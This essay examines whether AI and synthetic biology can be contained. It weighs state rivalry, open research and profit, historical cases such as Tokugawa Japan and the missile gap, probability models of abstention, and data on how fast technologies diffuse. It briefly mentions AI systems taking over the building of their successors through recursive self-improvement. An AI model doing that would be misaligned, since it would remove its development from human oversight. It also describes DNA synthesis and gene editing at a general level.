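# Is the spread of AI and biotechnology inevitable? State rivalry, open research and profit as arguments that it cannot be stopped

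## The claim that AI and biotechnology cannot be stopped

The inevitability claim is that AI and biotechnology will advance and spread whatever any person, company or state decides. Its supporters usually give three reasons: states compete, researchers publish, and companies seek profit. The claim matters for policy because, if it is true, a ban, a pause or an export control may do no more than change who gets the technology first.

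The best-known recent version of this claim is in *The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and now heads Microsoft AI, and Bhaskar is a writer and publisher. Their first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible". In an excerpt released by the publisher in 2025, Suleyman defines containment as the ability to control, limit and, if necessary, shut down a technology at any stage of its development or deployment.

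### The basics of the two technologies

In this debate, AI mostly means large models that learn from data, especially frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time. A developer needs chips, data and methods to build one, and the result is a file of weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. During training, the model predicts something, such as the next word in a passage, and a program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This cycle repeats across an enormous body of text, code and images, on many thousands of specialised chips. Further rounds of training reward answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The methods are the design of the model and the procedure for training it, including the know-how that keeps so many chips working together.

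Some of these ingredients spread more easily than others. Chips are physical goods made in a few factories. A method can be described in a published paper. Weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware, or alter it, without paying to repeat the original training. Some developers publish the file (open weights), while others keep it on their own servers and sell access.

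In biotechnology, Suleyman and Bhaskar concentrate on synthetic biology, by which they mean designing new organisms or redesigning existing biological systems. The two most important techniques are DNA synthesis and gene editing. DNA synthesis makes a physical molecule from a written sequence. A machine adds the four chemical letters of DNA one after another in the chosen order, and a laboratory can then join short strands into longer ones. Laboratories order strands by mail or make them on a bench-top machine, which Suleyman and Bhaskar price at a few tens of thousands of dollars. Gene editing changes the DNA inside a living cell. In the most familiar method, CRISPR, a short molecule guides an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA, which the enzyme cuts. When the cell repairs the break, it either disables the gene or inserts a sequence that the researcher has supplied.

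Both fields are dual-use: the same knowledge or equipment serves beneficial and harmful ends. A laboratory that synthesises a piece of a virus to develop a vaccine uses the same kind of machine as one that wants the virus for a weapon. An AI model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who use them to break in.

### Waves and incentives

Suleyman and Bhaskar begin their argument with history. They define a wave as the worldwide spread of a generation of technology built around a new general-purpose technology, one with uses across most of an economy, such as electricity. They argue that, from stone tools to phones, almost every foundational technology has become cheaper and easier to use and then proliferated. They count 24 earlier general-purpose technologies, as Brad Worley notes in his review of the book for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, and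 treat the present wave as the 25th. They also say that most attempts at containment failed, including the Ottoman restrictions on printing.

This history is weaker evidence than it looks, because a technology is called "general-purpose" only if it has spread widely, so a list of such technologies cannot include any that stayed rare. In *AI's Wave* (2024), a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs also write that professional historians of technology would criticise the wave metaphor as simplistic.

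Besides their historical argument, Suleyman and Bhaskar list four features that make the present wave of technology harder to contain than earlier ones. AI and synthetic biology are "omni-use", a broader term than dual-use, because they have applications almost everywhere. They improve very fast. They are increasingly autonomous, so people supervise less of what they do. And their effects are asymmetric, meaning that a small group can do damage that once required an army or a state. To illustrate the asymmetry, Suleyman recalls a university seminar at which a professor described the falling price of DNA synthesisers and concluded that a single person today probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". The anecdote is good evidence that the equipment has become cheap, but much weaker evidence that a person with the machine could produce a working pathogen, which also takes practical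 laboratory skill.

Suleyman and Bhaskar name geopolitical competition, huge financial rewards and an open, distributed culture of research as incentives, and they expect scores of states and other actors to race ahead despite efforts at regulation. *Why We Won't Say No (Ch8)* (2026), a summary on the blog survival8, gives the main examples from their eighth chapter, "Unstoppable Incentives". After DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the Chinese government responded with a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Researchers earn prestige by publishing, and discoveries come from unexpected places. CRISPR grew out of obscure work on microbes in brackish water, and the graphics chips that now train AI models were developed for video games. Suleyman and Bhaskar also compare the AI boom with the British railway mania of the 1840s, in which many investors lost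 their capital but the country was left with the railway lines.

The same chapter adds two incentives, which the study guide SuperSummary lists as global challenges and ego. Climate change, ageing populations and scarce resources create demand for new materials, energy systems and medicines, which the authors think only new technology can meet. Ego covers the wish to be first, to build an empire, or to solve a problem because it is solvable, a motive the authors find among the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Both motives are real, but they mostly act through state rivalry, open research and profit. An ambitious scientist's work reaches the world through a publication or a company, and a government worried about energy supply pays for research or buys products.

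### The argument in premises

With those two incentives folded in, the argument runs as follows.

1. States build the technology because their rivals may build it.
2. Research is open, so knowledge escapes from whoever has it first.
3. Profit pays for building the technology and for selling it.
4. No actor can offset all three of these forces.

Therefore the technology spreads.

Rivalry, openness and profit are pressures, which prove little by themselves because people and governments often resist incentives. The argument needs the fourth premise to get from "many actors want this" to "nobody can stop it". Suleyman and Bhaskar defend that premise by arguing that no collective agent exists to act. They reject the common claim that "we" built the technology and so "we" can fix it, objecting that "there is no functional 'we' here" (quoted in Mitcham and Fuchs). The drivers also reinforce one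 another. National competition sharpens the rivalry between companies, academic prestige feeds start-ups, and the prospect of profit draws more people into research. Suleyman and Bhaskar compare this process to a slime mould, which rolls forward through many small contributions and finds a gap when something blocks its way.

That image contains a claim that needs its own evidence. If each driver can spread a technology alone, weakening one achieves nothing, but if the drivers work only in combination, a government that cuts off one may slow the spread considerably. For example, a state programme without commercial customers has to survive on public money, and a company without access to others' research has to repeat it. The following sections test the premises one by one, examining how strong each driver is and how much it depends on the others.

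Suleyman and Bhaskar do not accept the conclusion as final. They end their opening chapter by saying that containment does not look possible and yet "must be possible". Most of the book in effect defends the fourth premise, but the last part proposes ten steps towards containment that are meant to make the premise false. The steps include a safety research programme on the scale of Apollo, independent audits, export controls to gain time, governments that build technology themselves, and treaties modelled on the nuclear ones. They also propose to build the missing "we". Regulation is part of the plan, but Suleyman thinks it is too slow to suffice alone, according to SuperSummary's guide to the later chapters.

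Reviewers have found the second half less convincing than the first. Worley calls most of the steps grandiose and largely unattainable. Mitcham and Fuchs single out the comparison with Apollo. Putting a man on the moon was a daunting engineering task, they argue, whereas an international programme for AI safety would have to deal with conflicting governments and interests even if somebody paid for it. But they grant that recent moves in the European Parliament and the US Congress resemble the proposals about state involvement and international agreement. These criticisms do little to weaken Suleyman and Bhaskar's more modest claim that people can slow the wave for some time and in some areas.

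Another reason the authors avoid a plain ban is that they doubt states or corporations would give up such valuable technologies unilaterally, and they think a successful ban would also be dangerous. They write that societies that stop developing technology have tended to become unstable and lose the capacity to solve their problems. Tight control could require surveillance of everyone. The authors call it a dilemma that both pursuing and refusing the technologies may end in catastrophe. The dilemma concerns whether restraint is wise, which is a separate question from whether it is possible, though people in the debate often confuse the two.

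### Von Neumann and Joy

Most of the argument is much older than the book. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, a 1955 essay for *Fortune*, the mathematician John von Neumann called banning especially dangerous technologies a "pseudosolution". He argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them, and that military secrecy had worked for perhaps half a decade at best. Whoever broke a ban would gain a military advantage, so the ban would have to be enforced worldwide, and an authority strong enough to do that could exist only if states had already settled their conflicts. He added that prohibition went against the ethos of the industrial age. He put his hope instead in a sequence of "small, correct decisions".

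Von Neumann thus already had the first, second and fourth premises, but he wrote little about profit. His essay also shows how hard it is to predict which technologies will arrive. He thought that energy might be free within a few decades, and that people would probably be intervening deliberately in the climate on a similar timescale, to an extent difficult to imagine. Energy did not become free, and nobody took control of the weather. Scientific promise and military interest were not enough to bring about either outcome.

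Profit is central to Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (*Wired*, 2000). Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, feared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He wrote that governments had developed the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories, whereas corporations were developing the new technologies for sale, under competitive pressure. Nuclear weapons also require uranium that has to be mined and refined, while anyone can copy the ideas behind the new technologies. Joy's premises were close to those of *The Coming Wave*, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He thought it was not too late to change course and called for relinquishment, by which he meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision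 to abandon biological weapons, though he admitted that checking compliance among commercial firms would require inspection on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets.

### A warning and an objection

The claim has two opposing uses. Suleyman and Bhaskar use it as a warning. They describe forces that nobody controls because they want readers to build some control, and Suleyman writes that he would like nothing more than to be wrong. He also denies that the difficulty of control excuses the people who make the technology. Inventors may lose control over what others do with their work, but their own decisions in developing it still shape the outcome.

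People also use the claim to object to restrictions. If a technology will arrive anyway, a country that forbids it loses the benefits and lets someone else take the lead, while the danger remains. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) answered Joy along these lines within months, arguing that the developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course. He was objecting to relinquishment, and his argument leaves room for a good deal of regulation. Someone who wants to use the claim against milder rules, such as safety tests or licences, must also show either that the rules would slow the developers who obey them enough to put others ahead, or that the others would escape the rules altogether.

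In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei heads Anthropic, which builds frontier models, so he has a direct interest in the question, as Suleyman does. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. Only the first reason, which is the premise about rivalry, bears on feasibility; the other two are reasons for not wanting to stop. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible, so its own participation is a choice, whatever other developers would do.

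In the same essay, Amodei proposes legislation for frontier AI that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and place outside evaluators inside the companies. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over building their successors, and to govern the overall pace of frontier development. Amodei therefore objects to halting AI development but thinks slowing it is necessary. These positions are consistent only if people can slow AI development even though they cannot stop it.

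## What "inevitable" means, and what follows from it

People who call a technology inevitable may be making any of four claims:

- It will arrive and spread whatever anyone does. This is the inevitability claim in full.
- It will arrive if research continues.
- It will arrive whichever person, company or state abstains. This is a claim about replaceability, the degree to which someone else will do what one actor declines to do.
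- It will arrive soon.

Evidence for one of these claims does not establish another. Suppose that ten companies can build an AI model, and that any nine would carry on if the tenth withdrew. Each company is then replaceable, but a law that bound all ten could still stop the model. A laboratory may be a year away from making a dangerous strain of a virus, but its funder may still cancel the project. A technology that is certain to come if research continues may be three centuries away. States and scientists have also held back technologies that people once thought inevitable, in cases collected by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas.

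The argument's fourth premise, that no actor can offset the three drivers, is ambiguous in the same way. It is probably true of any single company or government, but several governments might do together what one cannot. The conclusion follows only if no group of actors could offset the drivers either, which facts about single actors cannot show.

### If research continues

*The Future of Humanity* (Nick Bostrom, 2009) gives a precise version of the claim about continued research, called the technological completion conjecture. Bostrom proposes that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ...". A possible technology is one consistent with physical laws and material constraints. The conjecture is about capabilities, such as the ability to edit a genome, and leaves open which device or method provides them.

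Bostrom argues that research priorities affect when a capability arrives, but not whether it eventually does. If nobody funds a capability directly, people may still reach it by another route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Gene synthesis fits the second pattern, since a laboratory can now order by mail a gene that once took a research team years to make.

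Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach, however long people tried. Or people might never develop some technology that they could have developed, even though other research continued. Permanent selective restraint would be an example of the second. Anyone who accepts the conjecture therefore assumes that such restraint eventually fails. Bostrom supports this assumption with general arguments about indirect routes to a technology and the falling difficulty of developing it, and does not examine particular laws, treaties or markets.

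The conjecture also sets no date, so a missing capability cannot refute it, because that capability may still come later. This makes it a poor guide to policy over the next few decades. Someone who accepts it completely can still believe that governments could delay an engineered pathogen for fifty years, which might be long enough to prepare vaccines and better detection. Bostrom stresses that obtaining a capability does not mean using it. He writes that the results depend on the order in which technologies arrive, the laws and institutions in place when they do, individual choices and chance.

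### Simultaneous invention

The main evidence for replaceability comes from the history of science. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, including the calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). Ogburn and Thomas argued that inventors combine elements their culture already has, so once those elements are available, several able people are likely to find the same combination.

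Robert Merton, another sociologist, later studied 264 such cases with Elinor Barber, and argued in 1961 that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He thought that many discoveries made by one person would also have been made by others if they had not read about the result and dropped their own work. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012), the patent scholar Mark Lemley came to a similar conclusion about famous inventions. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, both filed papers for the telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Lemley was criticizing the theory behind patents, which assumes that society must reward a lone genius to get an invention that nobody else would produce.

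Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave an example from AI in a 2025 podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Researchers had the basic ideas for training neural networks long before those ideas had much effect, because computing was too expensive. Once computing became cheap, any doctoral student could experiment. Dafoe infers that such breakthroughs could not have come much earlier, and were unlikely to come much later, because by then somebody would have stumbled on them.

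These findings are good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. The inventions they cover are not a random sample, because historians compile such lists by looking for coincidences, and nobody can count the ideas that only one person could have had. But Merton's point about abandoned work suggests that the lists also miss many coincidences.

We can infer much less about whole societies from these cases of simultaneous invention. Newton and Leibniz had read many of the same mathematicians, and Bell and Gray worked in the same country, with the same telegraph industry as a customer. The inventors reached the same result at about the same time because they shared knowledge, equipment and demand. A government that removed one of these shared conditions would have held them all back. Most of the classic cases also involve ideas or devices that one person or a small workshop could produce,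 whereas only someone with thousands of specialised chips can replace a company that stops building a frontier model.

### Competition between societies

Scholars have argued for decades over whether societies can decline a technology, usually under the heading of technological determinism. Dafoe wrote in a 2015 article that people mostly use the phrase to dismiss an opponent, and he sorted the views it covers. One view treats technology as an autonomous force with its own direction. Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine" in this way, and Jacques Ellul of "la technique", the efficient method that people choose under pressure. Another view, technological politics, is that groups pursue political aims through design. The standard example is the straight boulevards of Paris, which made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. A third, technological momentum, is that a system becomes harder to change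 once people have built it. For example, a city spread out for cars is hard to turn into a city for walking. The last view is that inventions have consequences their inventors did not intend, and that history follows from these unplanned effects.

Only the view of technology as an autonomous force comes close to the claim that its spread is inevitable. If technological politics is right, designers have a good deal of control. Momentum makes late changes harder but early choices more important. Unintended consequences reduce everyone's control but don't determine the outcome.

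Dafoe proposed a mechanism, military–economic adaptationism, that could produce determinism without treating technology as an agent. When a new technology appears, each group is free to ignore it, but one adopts it and gains wealth or military strength. That group then competes with its neighbours for land, trade or security, and they must adopt the technology too or lose resources to groups that have. After enough rounds, the surviving societies are mostly adopters, even if few people in any of them wanted the change. War need not be frequent, because governments and firms anticipate defeat and adapt beforehand.

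Historians who reject determinism often use the image of an open door. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) takes it from the military historian Alex Roland. In this image, people choose whether to open the door by inventing something, and then whether to walk through it. Dafoe counters that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

His main example is Japan. Dafoe says the Tokugawa government gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, and that Japan largely did without a technology it had mastered for about two centuries. (Historians dispute how complete the abandonment was.) In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships and demanded that Japan open to trade. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Japan's choice had lasted only as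 long as foreign powers were unable or unwilling to override it.

The case supports Dafoe's mechanism, but it also shows how slowly the mechanism can work. Japan's restraint lasted two hundred years, far longer than any proposed slowdown of AI. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that the sea protected Japan and that a state on the Asian steppe would have had much less freedom. He also doubted that fear of invasion determines modern Britain's housing policy. Dafoe granted that military competition has declined a great deal, though he thinks the fear of falling behind a rival still influences governments. Bertram's *International Competition in Historical Materialism* makes a similar argument about competition as part of a theory of history derived from Marx. Its claim is explicitly probabilistic: more advanced technology raises the chance that a state or culture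 will survive.

The mechanism also requires that the technology give its adopters an advantage, that at least one rival adopt it, and that the rivalry be harsh enough to punish those who do not. Models of two rivals, such as the prisoner's dilemma, show when the last condition holds. Competition does not favour a weapon that endangers its owner as much as the enemy, or a medical treatment that a country can buy later at a lower price. Even where Dafoe is right, his argument shows only that societies come under pressure to adopt useful technologies, so anyone applying it to AI or biotechnology has to say which capabilities bring a decisive advantage.

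### How much abstention is enough

Replaceability depends on the number of actors. Suppose *n* laboratories could each publish a dangerous piece of research, and each independently abstains with probability *p*. All of them abstain with probability *pⁿ*, so at least one publishes with probability 1 − *pⁿ*.

| Number of actors | Chance that each one abstains | Chance that at least one proceeds |
|---|---|---|
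| 10 | 0.9 | 65% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 63% |
| 100 | 0.999 | 10% |

If each of ten actors has a 90% chance of not publishing, it is still more likely than not that at least one will publish. One actor's promise changes little, because if one of the ten promises never to publish and keeps its word, the chance that somebody else publishes is still 61%. This is the arithmetic behind the remark "if we don't do it, someone else will".

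Adding years has the same effect as adding actors. If each of ten actors decides afresh every year and abstains with probability 0.99 each time, the chance that at least one proceeds within a decade is again 63%, because there are a hundred decisions. As the period lengthens, that chance approaches 100%, unless restraint grows more reliable or the number of actors falls. The calculation gives some support to Bostrom's conjecture in the long run, but it also allows for long delays.

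*The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, considers a group of well-meaning actors, any of whom can take some step alone. Each actor estimates the step's value, with some random error, and proceeds if the estimate is positive. The step therefore happens whenever the most optimistic member thinks it worthwhile, even if its true value is negative and nearly everyone else has judged it correctly. The larger the group, the higher its most optimistic estimate is likely to be. The paper recommends that members give weight to the others' judgement before acting, for example by following a vote. The model does not include rivalry or greed, so better motives would not remove the problem.

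Both the calculation and the simple version of the curse assume that the actors decide independently, but shared norms or laws link their decisions. Suppose ten laboratories are under a treaty that holds with probability 0.8. Each abstains with probability 0.99 if the treaty holds and 0.54 if it collapses. Any one laboratory's overall chance of abstaining is still 0.9, as in the first row of the table, but the chance that at least one proceeds falls from 65% to about 28%. It falls because decisions to proceed are now concentrated in the cases where the treaty collapses, and the treaty usually holds. Law can also make each actor's restraint more reliable, and a licence requirement can reduce the number of actors able to proceed.

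This is less reassuring if one defector is enough to do the damage. One laboratory that releases the sequence of a dangerous pathogen, or one company that publishes its model's weights, may make everyone else's restraint useless. But if the worry is how many armies use autonomous weapons, nine out of ten abstaining would be a considerable success.

### Whether the belief helps to produce the outcome

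The calculation treats each actor's willingness to abstain as fixed, but that willingness may depend on what the actor expects the others to do. If ten actors would each abstain with probability 0.99, and the belief that somebody will proceed anyway lowers that probability to 0.9, the chance that at least one proceeds rises from 10% to 65%. Merton called such a belief a self-fulfilling prophecy. His example, which Jedlička applies to expectations about AI, is a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money.

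This could happen with AI in several ways. Legislators who think a limit is impossible will not draft one, and an engineer who expects a rival to build the system anyway has less reason to refuse. Government promises can have a similar effect. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites research by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach on AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable, and Bareis and Katzenbach argue that this leads to a "lock-in", in which investments must produce returns and promises must be kept.

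Oldenburg and Papyshev go further and argue that the main camps in the debate about AI risk all treat its course as predetermined. They compare one text from each of three camps, but two of the texts fit this description badly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that AI will kill everyone, calls for international action to halt or strictly control its development, which would be pointless if nothing could stop it. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms, holds that people can refuse harmful systems even when it is possible to build them. The remaining text, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, also treats regulation as a real obstacle to technology.

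*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), by Rachel Leach, is the closest study of the idea of inevitability among lawmakers. Leach analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. She classified the witnesses by the interest they represented and grouped passages by theme. Three ideas recurred: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it for the sake of American values.

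William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company NVIDIA, told the senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", because anyone can read the algorithms and send the software anywhere. Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a proposed pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. Leach concludes that Blumenthal's belief that AI was inevitable led him to rule out laws that would slow it. She also points out that industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable but so fragile that regulation might stifle it.

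A witness could resolve that apparent contradiction by saying that AI will advance somewhere in the world whatever Congress does, but that regulation would slow it in the United States. The witness would then be conceding that law can affect who builds the technology and how fast.

Leach shows that senators and industry witnesses used the same language, but her method cannot show that the witnesses changed the senators' minds or that the idea changed a law. She gives representative quotations but not how often each theme occurred, and she puts the number of witnesses at 21 in one place and 16 in another. She attributes the belief to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, based on his assumptions, and acknowledges that he did not state it. The witnesses also did not all agree, since Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had signed the open letter that asked for a six-month pause. Blumenthal had doubts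 about a pause but still supported strong rules. In September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body should license advanced models.

There is more direct evidence that companies have promoted the expectation of a race. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 opponents of a California bill to require safety tests for powerful models warned, on a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz,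 that the bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration's AI plan mentions China more than 30 times.

Transformer also reports that AI+, the Chinese government's main plan for AI, focuses on using AI throughout industry and does not mention AGI, and that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power. A complaint at a 2025 conference in Shanghai comes close to showing a self-fulfilling effect. A Chinese participant said that the American plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety limits.

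Some caution is due here as well, because the article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Transformer's editor and others, and the publication's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also paid for some of the policy work the article describes. But a company can profit from a true claim, and the heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, have said they want to build AGI. Promoters of the race story also disagree about what to do. Anthropic has used it to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, while NVIDIA argues that America wins by selling its technology abroad.

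### The German bomb and the missile gap

Two episodes from the twentieth century allow a better test, because historians now know what the feared rival was doing.

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, mostly written by the physicist Leo Szilard, which warned that uranium could lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling ore from the Czech mines it had seized. The warning led by stages to the Manhattan Project, whose first purpose was to beat Germany to the bomb. Germany never made a sustained effort to build one. *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) treats the letter as a model of how a warning can set off the race that people fear.

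The fear of a German bomb was reasonable when it arose, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only months earlier. But it was mistaken for most of the project's life. In late 1944 an Allied scientific mission found papers in Strasbourg indicating that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards. Nearly everyone else stayed, and the United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany had surrendered. By then the project had money, staff and a new enemy to use the weapon against, so it could continue without its original justification. Without the fear of a German bomb, the United States would probably have started later or spent less. Someone might still have built a bomb eventually, since several countries had access to the physics.

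The missile gap was a similar mistake. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the error by boasting about Soviet production, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed gap in 1960. In September 1961, using photographs from the first reconnaissance satellites, American intelligence put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had. The United States still went ahead with a build-up that included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union expanded its force during the 1960s and had more land-based missiles than the United States by about 1970.

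The sequence fits a self-fulfilling belief, in which one side arms against an imaginary lead and the other then builds up its forces in response. But American manufacturers and the Air Force wanted the missiles anyway, and Soviet leaders had other reasons to expand their arsenal, including their retreat over Cuba in 1962.

In both episodes the fear turned out to be exaggerated, so they cannot show how often such fears are wrong. In 1949 American intelligence thought that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb by the middle of 1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. People who expect a rival to press ahead may be right, and telling them that their belief creates the race will not stop a rival who is already racing. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe gave a related reply to scholars who think talk of inevitability robs citizens of choice. He would rather not give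 people who want to shape history "a naive model of what's possible", because they would spend their effort on changes that the system resists and neglect changes that would last.

If both sides in a rivalry stop believing in the race, both may be able to slow down, but a side that stops believing alone may find itself in Japan's position in 1853. A government therefore has to weigh the risk of arming needlessly, when its rival would have held back, against the risk of falling behind a rival that does not. It can reduce both risks by finding out what the rival is doing. Satellites let the United States correct its estimate of Soviet missiles in about a year, but it had no comparable view of the German laboratories until Allied troops reached them.

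## What it means for a technology to spread

The spread, or diffusion, of a technology can mean growth in the number of people who know how to do something, who can do it, or who actually do it. These numbers may differ widely. Germany's wartime physicists, for example, understood nuclear fission but could not build a bomb.

### Knowledge, capability and use

Knowledge spreads through papers, lectures and people who change jobs. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and anyone can read how it works. The CRISPR method of gene editing has been public since 2012, and undergraduates now learn it.

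A capability spreads when more actors can produce the result themselves, which takes equipment, materials, money and skill as well as knowledge. Many thousands of engineers understand the transformer, but only a few companies can train a frontier model. Gene editing is much easier to adopt because a laboratory can order the enzyme and the guide molecule by mail. Thousands of laboratories now edit cells routinely.

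The use of a technology can spread to people who have neither the knowledge nor the capability to build it. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), thinks ChatGPT probably has close to a billion weekly users, and hardly any of them could build a language model. In gene editing, use lags behind capability. Regulators first approved a CRISPR medicine, Casgevy, for sickle-cell disease in late 2023, but few patients have received it, partly because it costs $2.2 million in the United States and requires chemotherapy and a long hospital stay.

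Some kinds of spread are easier to undo than others. A company can switch off an online service and end its use within a day, but nobody can recall a published method. A capability can lapse when equipment wears out or skilled people retire, unless somebody has put it into a form that others can copy. A model's published weights are one such form, although they do not enable a user to train the model's successor.

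The kind of spread that matters depends on the danger. A single group able to make a pathogen would be a threat even if nobody else used the technique, whereas the effect of AI on employment depends on how many firms use it.

### How long earlier technologies took

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, estimates how quickly countries adopt technologies. It covers 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, telephones, cars and the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

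Comin and Hobijn estimated when countries adopted a technology by looking at how its use grew afterwards. In their model, use rises steeply after a technology arrives and then settles towards a steady trend, so the shape of the curve shows how long ago adoption began. For steam and motor ships, the method gives 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. It gave plausible and precise dates for only 836 of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with enough data.

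The lags vary widely. In the 2008 version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn reported a mean lag of 47 years and a median of 35. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, a technology invented ten years later than another spread 4.3 years faster. This trend was almost as strong before 1950 as after, so it began long before computers.

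*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found a mean lag of 41 years. The internet took 6 years and fourth-generation mobile networks 2. Some fairly recent physical technologies took much longer. Electric cars took 37 years from a 1973 prototype, and solar power 56 years from the first silicon cell. A country can also adopt a technology but make little use of it. On average, developing economies used these technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced economies.

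Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that rich and poor countries had both widely adopted, so these averages cannot show how likely a new technology is to spread. They also measure use, and a country can have many telephones without being able to make one.

Software may spread faster than most of these technologies. A copy costs almost nothing, and much of the world already has the phones and networks to carry it, whereas each country had to build its own railways. ChatGPT gained its users in a little over three years. But Fink and colleagues point out that firms often have to learn new skills and reorganise their work before they profit from a technology, and copying a program does not do that for them. Online AI services also run on the supplier's servers, so the supplier can cut off a customer much more easily than it could stop them using a machine it had already delivered.

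### Falling cost and the moving frontier

Capability spreads partly because the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute such falls to chips that perform more calculations per dollar and better algorithms that need fewer calculations for the same result.

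In their model, a developer spends an amount of money *i* on training. The chips convert that money into a number of operations, *b = f_h(i)*, and the training method converts the operations into performance, *p = f_a(b)*. As both functions improve over time, they have two effects:

- **Access effect:** a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it.
- **Performance effect:** a given budget buys higher performance, for the largest developers as well as the smallest.

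Pilz, Heim and Brown adapted both effects from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which described them for data instead of computing power. Together the effects explain how an AI capability can spread while only a few developers remain at the frontier. Smaller developers reach the level the leaders were at last year, but the same improvements have let the leaders advance further.

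Suppose a training run costs $100 million and the cost of the same result falls by a factor *r* each year. After *t* years the cost is $100 million divided by *rᵗ*, so it reaches $1 million when *rᵗ* = 100, or *t* = ln 100 / ln *r*. That takes about 4.2 years if costs fall threefold a year, or about 2.6 years if they fall sixfold. Many universities and medium-sized companies could then afford to train the model.

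Meanwhile, the largest developers would be spending more. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. At that rate, a $100 million budget would become about $4.7 billion in 4.2 years, and each dollar would go a hundred times as far as before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computing power used to train the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, it would grow more than 800-fold over the same period.

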